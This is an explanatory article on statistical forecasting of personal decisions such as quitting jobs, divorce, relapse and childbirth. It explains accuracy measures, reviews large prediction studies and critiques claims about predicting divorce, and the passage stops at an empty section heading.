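# Forecasting individual life decisions and the ethics of acting on such forecasts

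## What a forecast about one person says, and how its accuracy is measured

Forecasting individual life decisions means using statistical models to estimate how likely a particular person is to take some step within a stated period, such as quitting a job, ending a marriage, starting to drink again or leaving an insurer. Employers, insurers, clinics and researchers build these models from data on many people whose later choices they know. They look for patterns that separate those who took the step from those who did not, then apply the patterns to people whose choices still lie ahead. The result for each person is an estimated probability, which practitioners call a forecast or a score. Human-resources departments call an employee's estimated chance of quitting "flight risk".

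Whether a forecast is accurate and whether anyone should act on it are separate questions. An employer can use a very accurate forecast to push out employees who have not yet done what it predicts. Accuracy is the easier question to settle, but there are several ways to measure it, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Decisions and events

*An investigation of big life decisions* (Camilleri, 2023) counts something as a decision only if the person knew of at least two options and consciously chose one, which excludes events such as the death of a loved one. It lists 58 types of decision, based on those that 62 people described, including quitting a job, getting divorced, and beginning or quitting an addiction. Changing insurers is a smaller decision and isn't on the list, but companies forecast it with the same methods used for bigger ones and for much the same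 reason, to act before the customer leaves.

Records often don't show whether a person made a decision or someone else made it for them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only voluntary departures as quits and counts layoffs and dismissals, which the employer starts, separately. If a company's personnel file records only leaving dates, a model built on it will partly forecast the company's own decisions. Similarly, one spouse may decide to divorce while the other does not, and the record may look the same for both.

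Relapse is somewhere between a decision and an event. Clinicians distinguish a lapse, a single instance of drinking against one's own goal, from a relapse, a full return to harmful drinking, and every relapse begins with a lapse (*Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages*). Researchers have long disagreed about how far a person chooses either one. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, points out that most people who meet the criteria for addiction stop using illegal drugs by about the age of 30, usually without professional help, and under pressures that also influence ordinary choices, such as the law, money and the wish for a family's respect. Defenders of the disease view, as in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, stress how inflexible drug use becomes.

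Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction*, place addictive behaviour near the middle of a continuum from reflexes to deliberate action. They argue that people with an addiction can still control what they do, but need far more effort than others to take up an alternative. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. If incentives change drug use, the desire for the drug is not irresistible, but this does not show that drinking again is as free a choice as switching insurers.

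### Three kinds of data

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) name three main types of data that follow individuals over time: surveys, administrative records and digital traces.

Surveys are a direct way to learn about people's intentions and feelings, such as whether someone is thinking of leaving. But they cost money, some people decline to answer, and others say what they think the surveyor wants to hear.

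Organisations keep administrative records, such as tax and marriage registers, payrolls and insurance claims, for purposes other than forecasting. These records cover nearly everyone each organisation deals with, but they leave out whatever it had no reason to write down, which usually includes how people felt about the events recorded.

Most digital traces are passive data, which a system records without asking the person, such as call logs, location, or email metadata (who wrote to whom and when, without the text). *Diagnostic digital phenotyping in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders*, a review of psychiatric research with phones and sensors, distinguishes active methods, which need the person to do something such as answer a prompt, from passive methods, which collect data automatically. A single phone can do both, asking about mood at noon and logging location all day. People generally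 know what they told a survey, but few could say what their call log reveals about them.

### A probability, a period and a group

If an employee has a 30 percent score for quitting within a year, about 30 in 100 people with the same recorded characteristics quit within that time. Whether she quits or stays, the outcome does not show that the score was wrong. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a patient's estimated risk as the probability of the event among people who share the patient's values on the variables in the model.

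A forecast about one person depends on which variables the modeller picked. *On Individual Risk* (2014) uses the example of a man called Sam and his risk of dying in the next 12 months. If people are sorted by age, sex and smoking, Sam belongs to a group with one death rate. Adding alcohol and exercise puts him in a smaller group with a different rate. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and more data does not solve it. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate whether ovarian tumours were malignant, varying the method, the measurements and the hospital. The models ranked patients very well on average, but for a single patient the middle 95 percent of the scores spanned 39 percentage points on average, even when the models were trained on 10,000 patients. An employer who buys scores of how likely employees are to quit from two good suppliers should expect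 the scores to differ for particular employees.

The period matters as much as the group. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average quits rates by industry and region, not seasonally adjusted*, quits in the United States came to 2.0 percent of employment in an average month of 2025. The figure was 4.2 percent in accommodation and food services and 0.8 percent in government. Two percent sounds tiny, but it is a monthly rate, and over twelve months it adds up to about 24 quits for every 100 jobs. (That does not mean that 24 percent of employees quit, since the same job can lose several people in a year.)

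The base rate is the share of a group who do the predicted thing within the forecast period, and it determines how impressive an accuracy figure is. Westrick-Payne's *Divorces in the Last Year and Divorce Rates* (2025) puts the US rate for 2024 at 14.2 divorces per 1,000 married women. A forecast that no married woman will divorce within the year is therefore right nearly 99 percent of the time, without any model. The rate also depends on the denominator. Westrick-Payne's *Refined Divorce Rate in the U.S.* (2025) counts only married women, the people at risk of divorce, whereas the crude rate divides by the whole population, including children, and so is much lower.

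Because relapse is common, the simplest prediction is that everyone relapses, rather than that no one does. *Factors Associated with Relapses in Alcohol and Substance Use Disorder* reports relapse rates of around 70 percent one year after treatment, so that prediction would be right about seven times in ten. Results vary between studies. One Turkish study found 61.8 percent after a year, and another found 60.8 percent after only six months.

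### One thousand employees

An invented example illustrates the measures. A company has 1,000 employees, and 100 of them quit within a year, so the base rate is 10 percent. At the start of the year, a model flagged 200 employees as likely to quit, and 60 of them did.

| | Quit | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

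**Accuracy** is the share of people the model sorted correctly. Here it is 82 percent, counting the 60 flagged employees who quit and the 760 unflagged employees who stayed. A manager who predicted that nobody would quit would score 90 percent, but that prediction would be useless because it picks out no one. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, describes the same problem in screening for rare conditions, where a model that puts every patient in the majority class scores high but has no clinical value.

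**Precision** is the share of flagged people who do what the model predicted, here 60 of 200, or 30 percent. **Recall** is the share of people who do it whom the model had flagged, here 60 of 100, or 60 percent. Precision matters to an employee who wonders what a flag implies about her, while recall matters to a company that wants to know how many departures the model will miss. Most of these flags are false alarms, but flagged employees still quit at three times the average rate of 10 percent and six times the 5 percent rate of unflagged employees.

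Precision and recall both depend on the cut-off. If the company flags only the people with the highest scores, precision will normally rise and recall will fall. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the cut-off should depend on how serious a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Acting on everyone with a score of 10 percent or more means accepting up to nine false alarms for each correct flag. That may be reasonable if the action is a friendly conversation, but probably not if it is a large bonus.

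**AUC** measures accuracy without requiring a cut-off. It is the chance that the model ranks a random person who quit above a random person who stayed, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one quitter and one stayer. The model ranked 45,600 pairs correctly by flagging only the quitter, and 5,600 incorrectly by flagging only the stayer. The other 38,800 pairs are ties, which count as half each. The AUC is therefore (45,600 + 19,400) / 90,000 = 0.72.

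AUC means the same thing whatever the base rate, as *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) explains, but precision changes with the base rate. Suppose the model is just as good at telling quitters from stayers, but the company wants a forecast for one month, in which only 20 of the 1,000 quit. The model still flags 60 percent of the quitters, or 12 people, and wrongly flags about 16 percent of the stayers, or about 152. AUC remains 0.72, but precision drops from 30 percent to about 7. A buyer who is told only the AUC therefore can't tell how many flags will be wrong. Van Calster and colleagues also reject a pass mark for AUC, since no value makes a model useful in itself.

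**Calibration** is agreement between scores and frequencies, so that about 20 percent of the people who score 20 percent do what was forecast. If the model in the example gives every flagged employee a score of 30 percent and everyone else 5 percent, it is calibrated, because those are the rates at which the two groups quit. Doubling every score, to 60 and 10 percent, doesn't change the order of employees, so AUC is still 0.72 and the same 200 people rank highest. But the scores now add up to 200 expected departures when only 100 employees quit, and an employee with a 60 percent score looks more likely than not to quit, although seven in ten of her group stay.

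**R²** is the share of variation in an outcome that a model explains. It is based on the gap between each person's score and what happened (1 for quitting, 0 for staying). These gaps are squared and added up, both for the model and for a forecast that gives everyone the average, here 10 percent. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the model's sum to the average forecast's sum. The average forecast has a sum of 90 and the calibrated model has a sum of 80, so the model's R² is 1 − 80/90, or about 0.11. The model with doubled scores has a sum of 100, for an R² of −0.11. The negative value means that the company would have had a smaller total squared error by giving everyone 10 percent, even though the doubled scores rank employees as well as the original scores do.

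A simple method might do almost as well as a complex model with an R² of 0.11, so the two have to be compared. The difference between their R² values is the complex model's **skill**, a term that Cantrell and colleagues borrow from weather forecasting, where a complex model has to beat the guess that tomorrow will be like today. Suppose the rule "flag the 200 newest employees" catches 54 quitters where the model caught 60. With calibrated scores, the rule has an R² of 0.08. The model's skill is then 0.03, which may not justify what the company paid for it.

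These figures mean little unless they come from an **out-of-sample test**, which uses people whose data were not used to build the model. With enough details about each employee, a flexible model can fit last year's departures perfectly, including coincidences such as three people who quit sharing a birthday, and then fail on this year's staff. Similarly, if a company tries a thousand models on one group of employees and reports the best result, part of that result is luck. Cantrell and colleagues therefore use one group of people to build the models, another to choose the best one and a third to measure its accuracy.

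Testing a model on people from the population it was built on may be too easy. Van Calster and colleagues call this internal validation and distinguish it from external validation, which uses people from another place, period or setting. For example, workers in the United States quit their jobs at an average monthly rate of 2.8 percent in 2022 and 2.0 percent in 2025. A model whose scores were well calibrated in 2022 would probably have given scores that were much too high in 2025, even if it still ranked people correctly.

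### Who is likely to leave, and whose mind an action would change

The measures so far concern who is likely to do something, but a company that wants fewer departures needs to know whose decision an action would change. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) sorts people into four groups by their response to an action. Applied to employees, the groups are persuadables, who stay only if the company acts; sure things, who stay either way; lost causes, who leave either way; and do-not-disturbs, who leave only if the company acts.

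If the company did nothing that year about the 200 flagged employees, the 60 who quit were some mixture of persuadables and lost causes, and the 30 percent precision doesn't show how many were of each type. The 140 who stayed were sure things or do-not-disturbs, so talking to them would at best have changed nothing and could have prompted some to quit. *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) describes a similar effect in customers who may already be thinking of cancelling a subscription and do so when the company contacts them.

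The person with the highest score can therefore be the wrong one to choose. Suppose one employee has a 60 percent chance of quitting, which a talk with her manager would lower to 58 percent, and another has a 20 percent chance, which a talk would lower to 8 percent. A manager with time for one talk should see the second employee. Uplift is how much an action changes a person's chance of doing something, which here is 2 percentage points for the first employee and 12 for the second. Since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the talk, a company can estimate uplift only by comparing groups, most reliably by choosing at random who gets the talk.

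## How predictable lives are: 484 outcomes in one American study

Most forecasts of life decisions concern a single outcome that someone had a reason to predict, so they give little idea of how predictable lives are in general. In October 2026 Cantrell and colleagues applied the same forecasting procedure to 484 outcomes from one survey. The outcomes range from a teenager's height to household income, and only some are decisions. Most were barely predictable from information six or more years old, and elaborate models rarely did much better than a single well-chosen fact.

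### The competition that came before

The data come from the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, called the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study until 2023. It follows children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, and includes a disproportionate number whose parents were unmarried. Interviewers surveyed the families when the child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They asked parents, teachers and, from age 9, the children about money, health, schooling, relationships and other subjects.

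Several years before the 484-outcome study, its organisers ran a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, using the same survey. Teams received the data up to age 9 and had to predict six things about each family when the child was 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, and whether the household had faced eviction, the caregiver had been laid off, or the caregiver had taken part in job training. Of the six, only job training is clearly the caregiver's choice.

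Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that the best models from 160 teams were only slightly better than a simple benchmark regression on four variables picked by an expert. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and close to 0 for the other four outcomes. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, so when one team predicted a family badly, the other teams usually did too.

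### One procedure for 484 outcomes

Six outcomes are too few to show whether some parts of life are more predictable than others. Cantrell and colleagues started with all 1,616 variables recorded at age 15, added 43 composite measures, and dropped 1,175 that would have been hard to compare, such as questions that only some people were asked. They also left out two questions about whether the teenager had ever liked a girl or a boy as more than a friend, because models that predict sexual orientation could harm people and the researchers foresaw no benefit that would offset the harm.

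The models could use more than 15,000 variables from birth to age 9. For each outcome, the researchers combined different ways of scaling the data and selecting 1 to 50 variables with 17 types of model, from linear regression to neural networks. With different settings for each type, this made up to 15,160 models per outcome.

To keep the choice of model separate from the test, the researchers divided the families into five groups and set one aside. They used the other four to build the models and choose the best one, then measured its accuracy on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had served once as the test. They worked with only half of the families, 2,121 of 4,242, and are keeping the rest for a single run after peer review.

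The procedure did about as well as the Challenge's winners on the five outcomes that both studies predicted, though the winners scored slightly higher on four. One reason may be that the Challenge's organisers picked the winners and calculated their reported scores using the same families.

### Accuracy and skill

The median R² was 0.03. R² was zero or below for 31 percent of the outcomes, so for those the chosen model did no better than guessing the average for everyone.

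A model with an R² of 0.03 still has some predictive power. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees, of whom 100 quit, a model would have that R² if 41 of the 200 people it flagged quit, compared with 59 of the other 800. Flagged employees would be nearly three times as likely to quit as the rest, but about four in five flags would be false alarms. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is also hard to compare between outcomes with different base rates, such as those in the Challenge, where 23 percent of caregivers had done job training but only 6 percent of households had faced eviction.

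Cantrell and colleagues found that the winning models usually predicted little better than a regression on the one variable most closely associated with the outcome. The median gain in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06. For 31 percent of all outcomes, the single-variable regression did better than the winning model, because with so few families the model that looks best during selection is often not the best on new people.

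Height seemed to be an exception. The winning model had an R² of 0.62 for the teenager's measured height, against 0.33 for a regression on sex alone. But when the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9 to the regression by hand, it also reached 0.62. A large gain over a benchmark may therefore only mean that the benchmark was too simple.

Physical characteristics were the most predictable outcomes on average. Outcomes about parents alone had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about the teenager alone. The gap also appeared among outcomes first measured at age 15, so it was not only because parents had answered the same questions in earlier surveys. Adults' lives may be more settled, but the study can't separate that from other differences.

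### Predicting that a marriage continues

The most predictable outcome was whether the child's main caregiver, usually the mother, was married to the other biological parent when the child was 15, with an R² of 0.63. A single variable, very probably whether the two were already married at an earlier survey, reached 0.58. Much of the predictability therefore probably comes from knowing their earlier marital status, rather than from forecasting a new life decision.

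An invented example shows how much such a fact can predict. Suppose 300 of 1,000 caregivers are married to the other parent when the child is 9. Six years later, 60 of the 300 have divorced, and 30 of the other 700 caregivers have married. A rule based only on who was married when the child was 9 gives the 300 an 80 percent chance of being married when the child is 15, and everyone else about 4 percent. Its R² is 0.61, but it gives the 60 who divorced the same chance as the 240 who stayed married.

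The 0.63 for marriage mostly reflects how long marriages last. It gives almost no information about which married couples will part, which is what a divorce forecast has to predict. The winning model's extra 0.05 may reflect some ability to spot couples about to change, but the margins of error of the two results overlap. Weight and income show the same persistence. The winning model had an R² of 0.59 for body mass index, where one variable reached 0.58, and both reached 0.53 for household income.

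### Newer models

Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods of the kind that organisations are likely to use. They did not test newer models that learn from whole sequences of life events, and they say such models might do better.

An early example is life2vec, a model that Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues describe in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023). They trained it on Danish registers of dated events covering health, education, occupation, income, address and working hours. They treated a life as a sequence of events, much as a sentence is a sequence of words, and used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. They report that their models beat existing ones by a wide margin on outcomes ranging from early death to aspects of personality.

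The registers held about six million people, far more than any long-running survey. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, tried to make up for the smaller size of surveys by starting from a language model that had already learned from ordinary text how, for example, an apprenticeship relates to a vocational certificate. They wrote out the lives of about 65,000 people in a German household survey as text, trained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. In the main test, the model was given a person's history up to a random point and had to predict the next event, from 20 types, and the person's age when it happened. They compared it with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

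| Method | Next event right | Event and age both right | Average error in age when the event was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| XGBoost | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 2.22 years |

LifeSentence was 3.4 percentage points better than XGBoost at naming the event. It got both the event and the age right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 percent for XGBoost. That is about 2.4 times as often, not the threefold improvement that Liu and colleagues claim in their abstract. Some of the gap may come from how they set up the comparison. XGBoost used one model to choose the event and a separate one to estimate the age, so the age did not depend on the event chosen. A model that estimates an average age will also often miss the exact year. If an event tends to happen at either 18 or 22, for example, the average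 is 20, an age at which it rarely happens.

The test also includes many nearly automatic events. Each period of work or study produces a start and an end, and after someone begins military service, the next event is almost always finishing it. Where the survey had no earlier record of retirement, Liu and colleagues entered one at age 67, a rule a model can learn. Marriage and divorce were much less regular. When the researchers inserted a false event into someone's history, LifeSentence spotted it almost every time if it concerned school or the military, but had the most trouble with relationship events. The overall success rate of 61.6 percent therefore doesn't mean the model can predict who will divorce.

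LifeSentence's task also differs from the one an employer or clinic faces. It predicts a person's next event, whenever that comes, but does not estimate the chance that the person will do a particular thing within a year. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no calibrated measure of uncertainty and say it needs one before anyone uses it for decisions about individuals.

### Asking people what they intend

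A Dutch competition tested newer models and larger records more directly. In it, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). Some used government registers on about six million people, and others used a survey for which the outcome was known for only 1,382 people.

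The small survey did better than the register data. The best survey model had a precision of 91 percent and a recall of 66 percent, while the best register model had 55 and 64 percent. Sivak and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, F1, which is 1 for a perfect model and drops sharply if either is low. The survey model scored 0.76 and the register model 0.59.

The comparison somewhat favors the survey, because 22 percent of the people in it had a child, against 15 percent in the registers, and F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. After adjusting for this, the researchers got 0.63 for the survey, with a margin of error that includes 0.59. But they also ran both models on the same people, the survey's test group, and the register model made larger errors. At the least, having millions of records did not make up for the information missing from the registers.

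The main thing they left out was people's intentions. A model that used only the survey's questions about whether and when people wanted a child scored 0.64, and just 38 percent of the survey models beat it. Two strong models performed substantially worse when the researchers removed those questions.

An employer might do better by asking staff about their plans than by analysing their personnel files. But an employee who plans to resign has good reason not to say so, whereas the Dutch respondents had little reason to hide their wish for a child from researchers.

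Newer models did not predict births any better. A version of life2vec and a language model trained on the registers both scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of a decision-tree method. This is one outcome in one country, but it makes it less likely that newer methods alone would have led Cantrell and colleagues to very different conclusions.

### Why the forecasts miss

When the Challenge's results came out, Sara McLanahan, a sociologist who helped run the families study, offered two explanations in an article by Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020). She said that either luck plays a major part in people's lives or social scientists' theories "are missing some important variables".

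Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, make the distinction more exact. If Y is the outcome, X is everything recorded about a person and f(X) is the model's prediction, then the expected squared error is the sum of two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first term after the equals sign is how much outcomes vary among people whose records are identical. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error because no model can remove it without different data. The second term, learning error, is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for people with that record. A larger sample reduces only learning error. Recording more about each person reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the model has more possible patterns to sort through. In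 the Challenge, models had 12,942 variables and only 2,121 families to learn from.

The researchers interviewed 40 families from the study to find the sources of irreducible error. Many of these families had a child whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a stable childhood until her father died, which happened after the last survey used for prediction. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, which no survey question covered. In the survey at age 9, Hennessey had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but in the interview she described fights and calls to the police.

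These stories illustrate the explanations but don't show how much each one matters. The families knew how the children had turned out, and it is easy to find a cause afterwards. Similar things presumably happened to children whose grades the model predicted well.

Noise in the outcomes may also explain the low scores. A boy called Charles reported a grade average of 1.75 for a term in which he took online classes in the basement and often played video games. The model had predicted 3.15, and his grades later recovered. If one-off lapses like this are common, averages over several measures should be easier to predict than single measures. Cantrell and colleagues found that they were, with a median R² of 0.06 for composite measures and 0.02 for the rest. This difference is too small for noise of this kind to be the main reason for the low scores.

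The Dutch results suggest that small samples are not the main reason either, at least for births. The register model scored 0.50 when the researchers trained it on as few people as the survey had, and it hardly improved beyond about 100,000 people. The survey model improved little beyond about 1,000. The 484-outcome study had thousands of variables and trained on only about 1,700 families in each round, so more families might help, but they are unlikely to turn an R² of 0.03 into a high one.

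Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much chance alone limits a forecast. They simulated people for whom only age, partnership and a fixed intention mattered, and left conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception to chance. Even a model given all three facts reached an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94 on the simulated survey, depending on how many births came from failed contraception. The true ceiling is probably lower, since real people's intentions and partners change. The best model on the real data scored 0.76, and missing information, imperfect methods and other kinds of luck must explain the gap between that score and the simulated ones.

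### What the low scores do and do not establish

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use the Challenge to argue that poor scores show something is unpredictable only if researchers have ruled out other explanations, such as too few people or missing variables. Neither the Challenge nor the 484-outcome study does this. Together, the two studies make a strong case that standard methods, applied to a survey of a few thousand families, predict little about most outcomes six years later, but they do not establish that lives are unpredictable in principle.

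The results also don't show that a company's forecast for the next three months would fail. Cantrell and colleagues point out that they used one survey and had no digital traces, such as phone records, and that accuracy probably falls as the period gets longer. Bella's father died between the survey and the outcome, which would have been much less likely if the two had been a day apart. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over very short periods and for outcomes such as marriage, where a person's past state is a good guide to their future one.

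In one respect, though, prediction was easier in the study than it is for a company. All the families answered the final survey in the same period, so the models were not tested under changed conditions, as an employer's model is when quit rates shift from one year to the next.

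## Divorce: the 90 percent claims and the tests on new couples

The marriage forecast in the American families study scored well mainly because most marriages last, and it was almost no help in identifying which couples would split up. John Gottman, a psychologist at the University of Washington, became famous for claiming he could identify them with about 90 percent accuracy. His critics say he got those figures by fitting formulas to couples whose outcomes he already knew. When other researchers tested their own formulas on couples not used to build them, accuracy fell substantially.

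### The laboratory and its figures

Gottman's team filmed couples in a laboratory, which reporters nicknamed the "love lab", while they discussed a disagreement for about 15 minutes. The researchers coded each spouse's words and changes in expression, tone and body language, and used sensors to detect physical signs of stress. The Gottman Institute's *Research FAQ* links four habits to early divorce: criticism, contempt, defensiveness and stonewalling, which means withdrawing from the conversation. Contempt is the strongest predictor of the four.

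*Can You Really Predict the Success of a Marriage in 15 Minutes* (2010), by the journalist Laurie Abraham in Slate, reviews the accuracy claims. In a 1998 article, Gottman's team reported 83 percent accuracy in telling which newlyweds had divorced three to six years after being filmed. Another report gave 91 percent from five minutes of tape. The University of Washington's *UW researchers can predict newlywed divorce, marital stability with 87 percent accuracy* (2000) also mentions the most quoted figure, 94 percent, which comes from a 1992 study that followed couples with a small child for three years.

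These figures look less impressive beside the base rate. In another of the team's studies, which the FAQ attributes to Gottman, Katz and Hooven, seven of 56 couples divorced, so a guess that nobody would divorce was right for 87.5 percent of them. In the team's favour, the FAQ reports that it picked out all seven of the couples who divorced, and the guess picks out none. (Accounts of the 1992 study differ on its size. The university gives 56 couples and the Gottman Institute 52, and 93.6 percent, the exact accuracy that the FAQ gives for it, is not a whole number of couples out of either.)

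### Formulas fitted to known outcomes

Abraham found that Gottman waited until he knew how the marriages of the 57 newlywed couples in the 1998 study had turned out. He then had a computer find the equation that best separated the divorced, happily married and unhappily married couples, using what the team had coded from the tapes. She had assumed that he predicted which couples would divorce, then waited to see whether he was right. He never tested the equation on a new group of couples, and each later paper had a new equation.

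A formula built this way will look accurate even if its inputs are useless. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin 20 times for each of 57 couples and uses the results to predict divorce. An ordinary regression fitted to those couples will have an average R² of 20/56, or about 0.36, because with so many measures and so few couples, some of the tosses happen to line up with the divorces. On new couples, the same formula would do worse than predicting the average for every couple. Measures of contempt surely carry more information than coin tosses, but a good fit to 57 couples doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from that information and how much from luck.

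The psychologists Richard Heyman and Amy Slep showed how large the effect can be in a 2001 paper, *The Hazards of Predicting Divorce Without Crossvalidation*. According to the psychiatrist who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, they built a formula from basic facts such as each spouse's education and employment, without watching any couple argue. Their data did not record divorces, so the formula predicted a low score on a scale of marital stability instead. It was right for 90 percent of the couples they had used to build it, about the accuracy Gottman had reported. When they applied it to other couples, accuracy dropped to about 70 percent, which the blogger says is roughly as accurate as predicting that no one will divorce.

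Heyman and Slep showed that 90 percent accuracy on the couples used to build a formula is no evidence of 90 percent accuracy on other couples. They did not show that Gottman's formulas would also have lost 20 points. Films of couples arguing may contain more lasting information than facts about schooling and jobs, but Gottman had very few couples, which makes a large drop more likely.

Other marriage researchers accept the criticism and apply it to the whole field. *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce* reviews studies linking early behaviour to later outcomes and concludes that "none of these studies are actually true prediction studies", because nobody predicted the outcomes before they were known.

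### Gottman's reply

The Gottman Institute rejects the criticism. It says that Gottman looked for patterns after the fact only once, in 1980, and that his next six studies were "true prediction". In each, it says, he began with a hypothesis about which factors lead to divorce, predicted which couples would divorce, and then followed them to check.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "prediction". According to Slate Star Codex, the institute counts a study as predictive if the researchers chose the variables in advance, even if they worked out how those variables relate to divorce afterwards. Choosing variables in advance reduces the role of luck, because researchers can't search through hundreds of measures for one that happens to fit. But they still set the weight given to contempt, and the cutoff score for labelling a couple as divorcing, using couples whose outcomes are known, which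 is enough to inflate accuracy in a small sample.

The institute also compares the newlyweds, 130 couples who stayed married and 17 who divorced, to white and red balls in an urn, and says the chance of sorting them blindly with 90 percent accuracy is about 1 in 10 to the power of 19. This doesn't answer Heyman and Slep, because the formula was fitted to couples whose outcomes were already known. It would only answer someone who thought Gottman had guessed blindly. Predicting that every couple would stay married would have been right 88 percent of the time.

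*A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002), by Gottman and his colleague Robert Levenson, is one of the papers the institute cites in its defence. In the abstract, they call the model "post hoc" and put the word "predict" in quotation marks. Of 79 couples, 21 had divorced over 14 years, and the model uses only those 21, so it can't be used to predict whether a couple will divorce. Among the 21, volatile emotion was associated with earlier divorce and emotional flatness with later divorce. The university's own magazine was less careful, reporting in *Predicting Which Marriages Will Fail* (Joseph, 2002) that the two men say they can predict which couples will divorce and when.

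The institute also says other teams have replicated the findings. That may well be true of the general pattern, that couples who treat each other with contempt divorce more often. But the 90 percent claim is about the accuracy of a particular formula, which could fail in every new sample even if the general pattern held. The institute has partly retreated from that claim. It calls the 94 percent figure "a source of confusion", and says that what Gottman can tell a couple is that they are behaving like the couples who divorced in the 1992 study.

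### What a 90 percent test would tell a couple

Suppose a test did work on new couples, and gave the right answer for 90 percent of those who will divorce within a year and 90 percent of those who won't. Fewer than 2 percent of US marriages end in a given year. If we round that up to 2 percent, 200 of 10,000 couples will divorce, and the test flags 180 of them. It also flags 980, or a tenth, of the 9,800 who will stay married. So 180 of the 1,160 flagged couples, or about 16 percent, will divorce.

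A flagged couple would still be nearly eight times as likely to divorce as the average couple, so the test would be informative. But five in six flagged couples would stay married through the year. For half of the flagged couples to divorce, the test would have to correctly identify more than 98 percent of lasting marriages instead of 90 percent.

The result depends heavily on how common divorce is in the group:

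| Share of couples who divorce | Flagged, out of 10,000 | Flagged and divorced | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about one year) | 1,160 | 180 | 16% |
| 16% (by year six, in Slate) | 2,280 | 1,440 | 63% |
| 50% (a sample chosen to be half divorced) | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% |

Abraham did a similar calculation for the 1998 study. She used the 16 percent divorce rate and, because Gottman had not published separate error rates, assumed that the formula was wrong for 20 percent of the couples who divorced and 20 percent of those who didn't. On those assumptions, 43 percent of the couples it predicted would divorce would have done so.

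The institute advises couples who get a bad result to change the way they treat each other rather than separate. That is sensible advice if the change lowers their risk, but the accuracy of a forecast doesn't measure this uplift. Slate Star Codex mentions a large government-funded trial of several relationship courses, including one based on Gottman's work. None of the courses improved marital outcomes, and couples in the comparison group stayed together slightly more often.

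### Questionnaires answered after the divorce

Newer studies report even higher accuracy using machine learning and the Divorce Predictors Scale, a questionnaire that draws on Gottman's therapy. One widely used dataset contains the answers of 170 couples, about half of whom had already divorced when they answered. Models trained on it can tell the divorced couples from the rest with around 98 percent accuracy.

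Divorced people who answer questions about their marriage know how it ended, and that affects what they remember. According to Slate Star Codex, Gottman himself found that couples in deep trouble project their present hostility onto the past and say they always knew the marriage was a mistake. If someone says after a divorce that the arguments always started badly, the answer is partly a result of the divorce. The model is therefore identifying people who have already divorced, which is much easier than predicting which married people will.

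Testing the formula on couples held back from the fitting guards against a lucky fit, but it does not solve this problem. Those couples also answered after the outcome was known, so their answers contain the same hint. Researchers making a forecast would need to question couples who were all still married and then follow them for several years, and far fewer than half of those couples would divorce.

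Some published figures are also hard to take at face value because they are inconsistent. The abstract of *Predicting Divorce Prospect Using Ensemble Learning*, another questionnaire study, gives an accuracy of 100 percent but precision and recall of about 97 percent. A model that classifies everyone correctly also has 100 percent precision and recall, so these figures can't all describe the same test.

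*Divorce prediction using machine learning algorithms in Ha'il region, KSA*, a Saudi study, reports accuracies between 80 and 92 percent with the same scale. It suggests that ministries that deal with families could use the scale for screening, and that early detection would save thousands of families. The first row of the table above would apply to a ministry that screened ordinary married couples. Even if the scale were 92 percent accurate for them, most of the families it flagged would be in no danger of divorce that year.

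### Forecasts for couples the model had not seen

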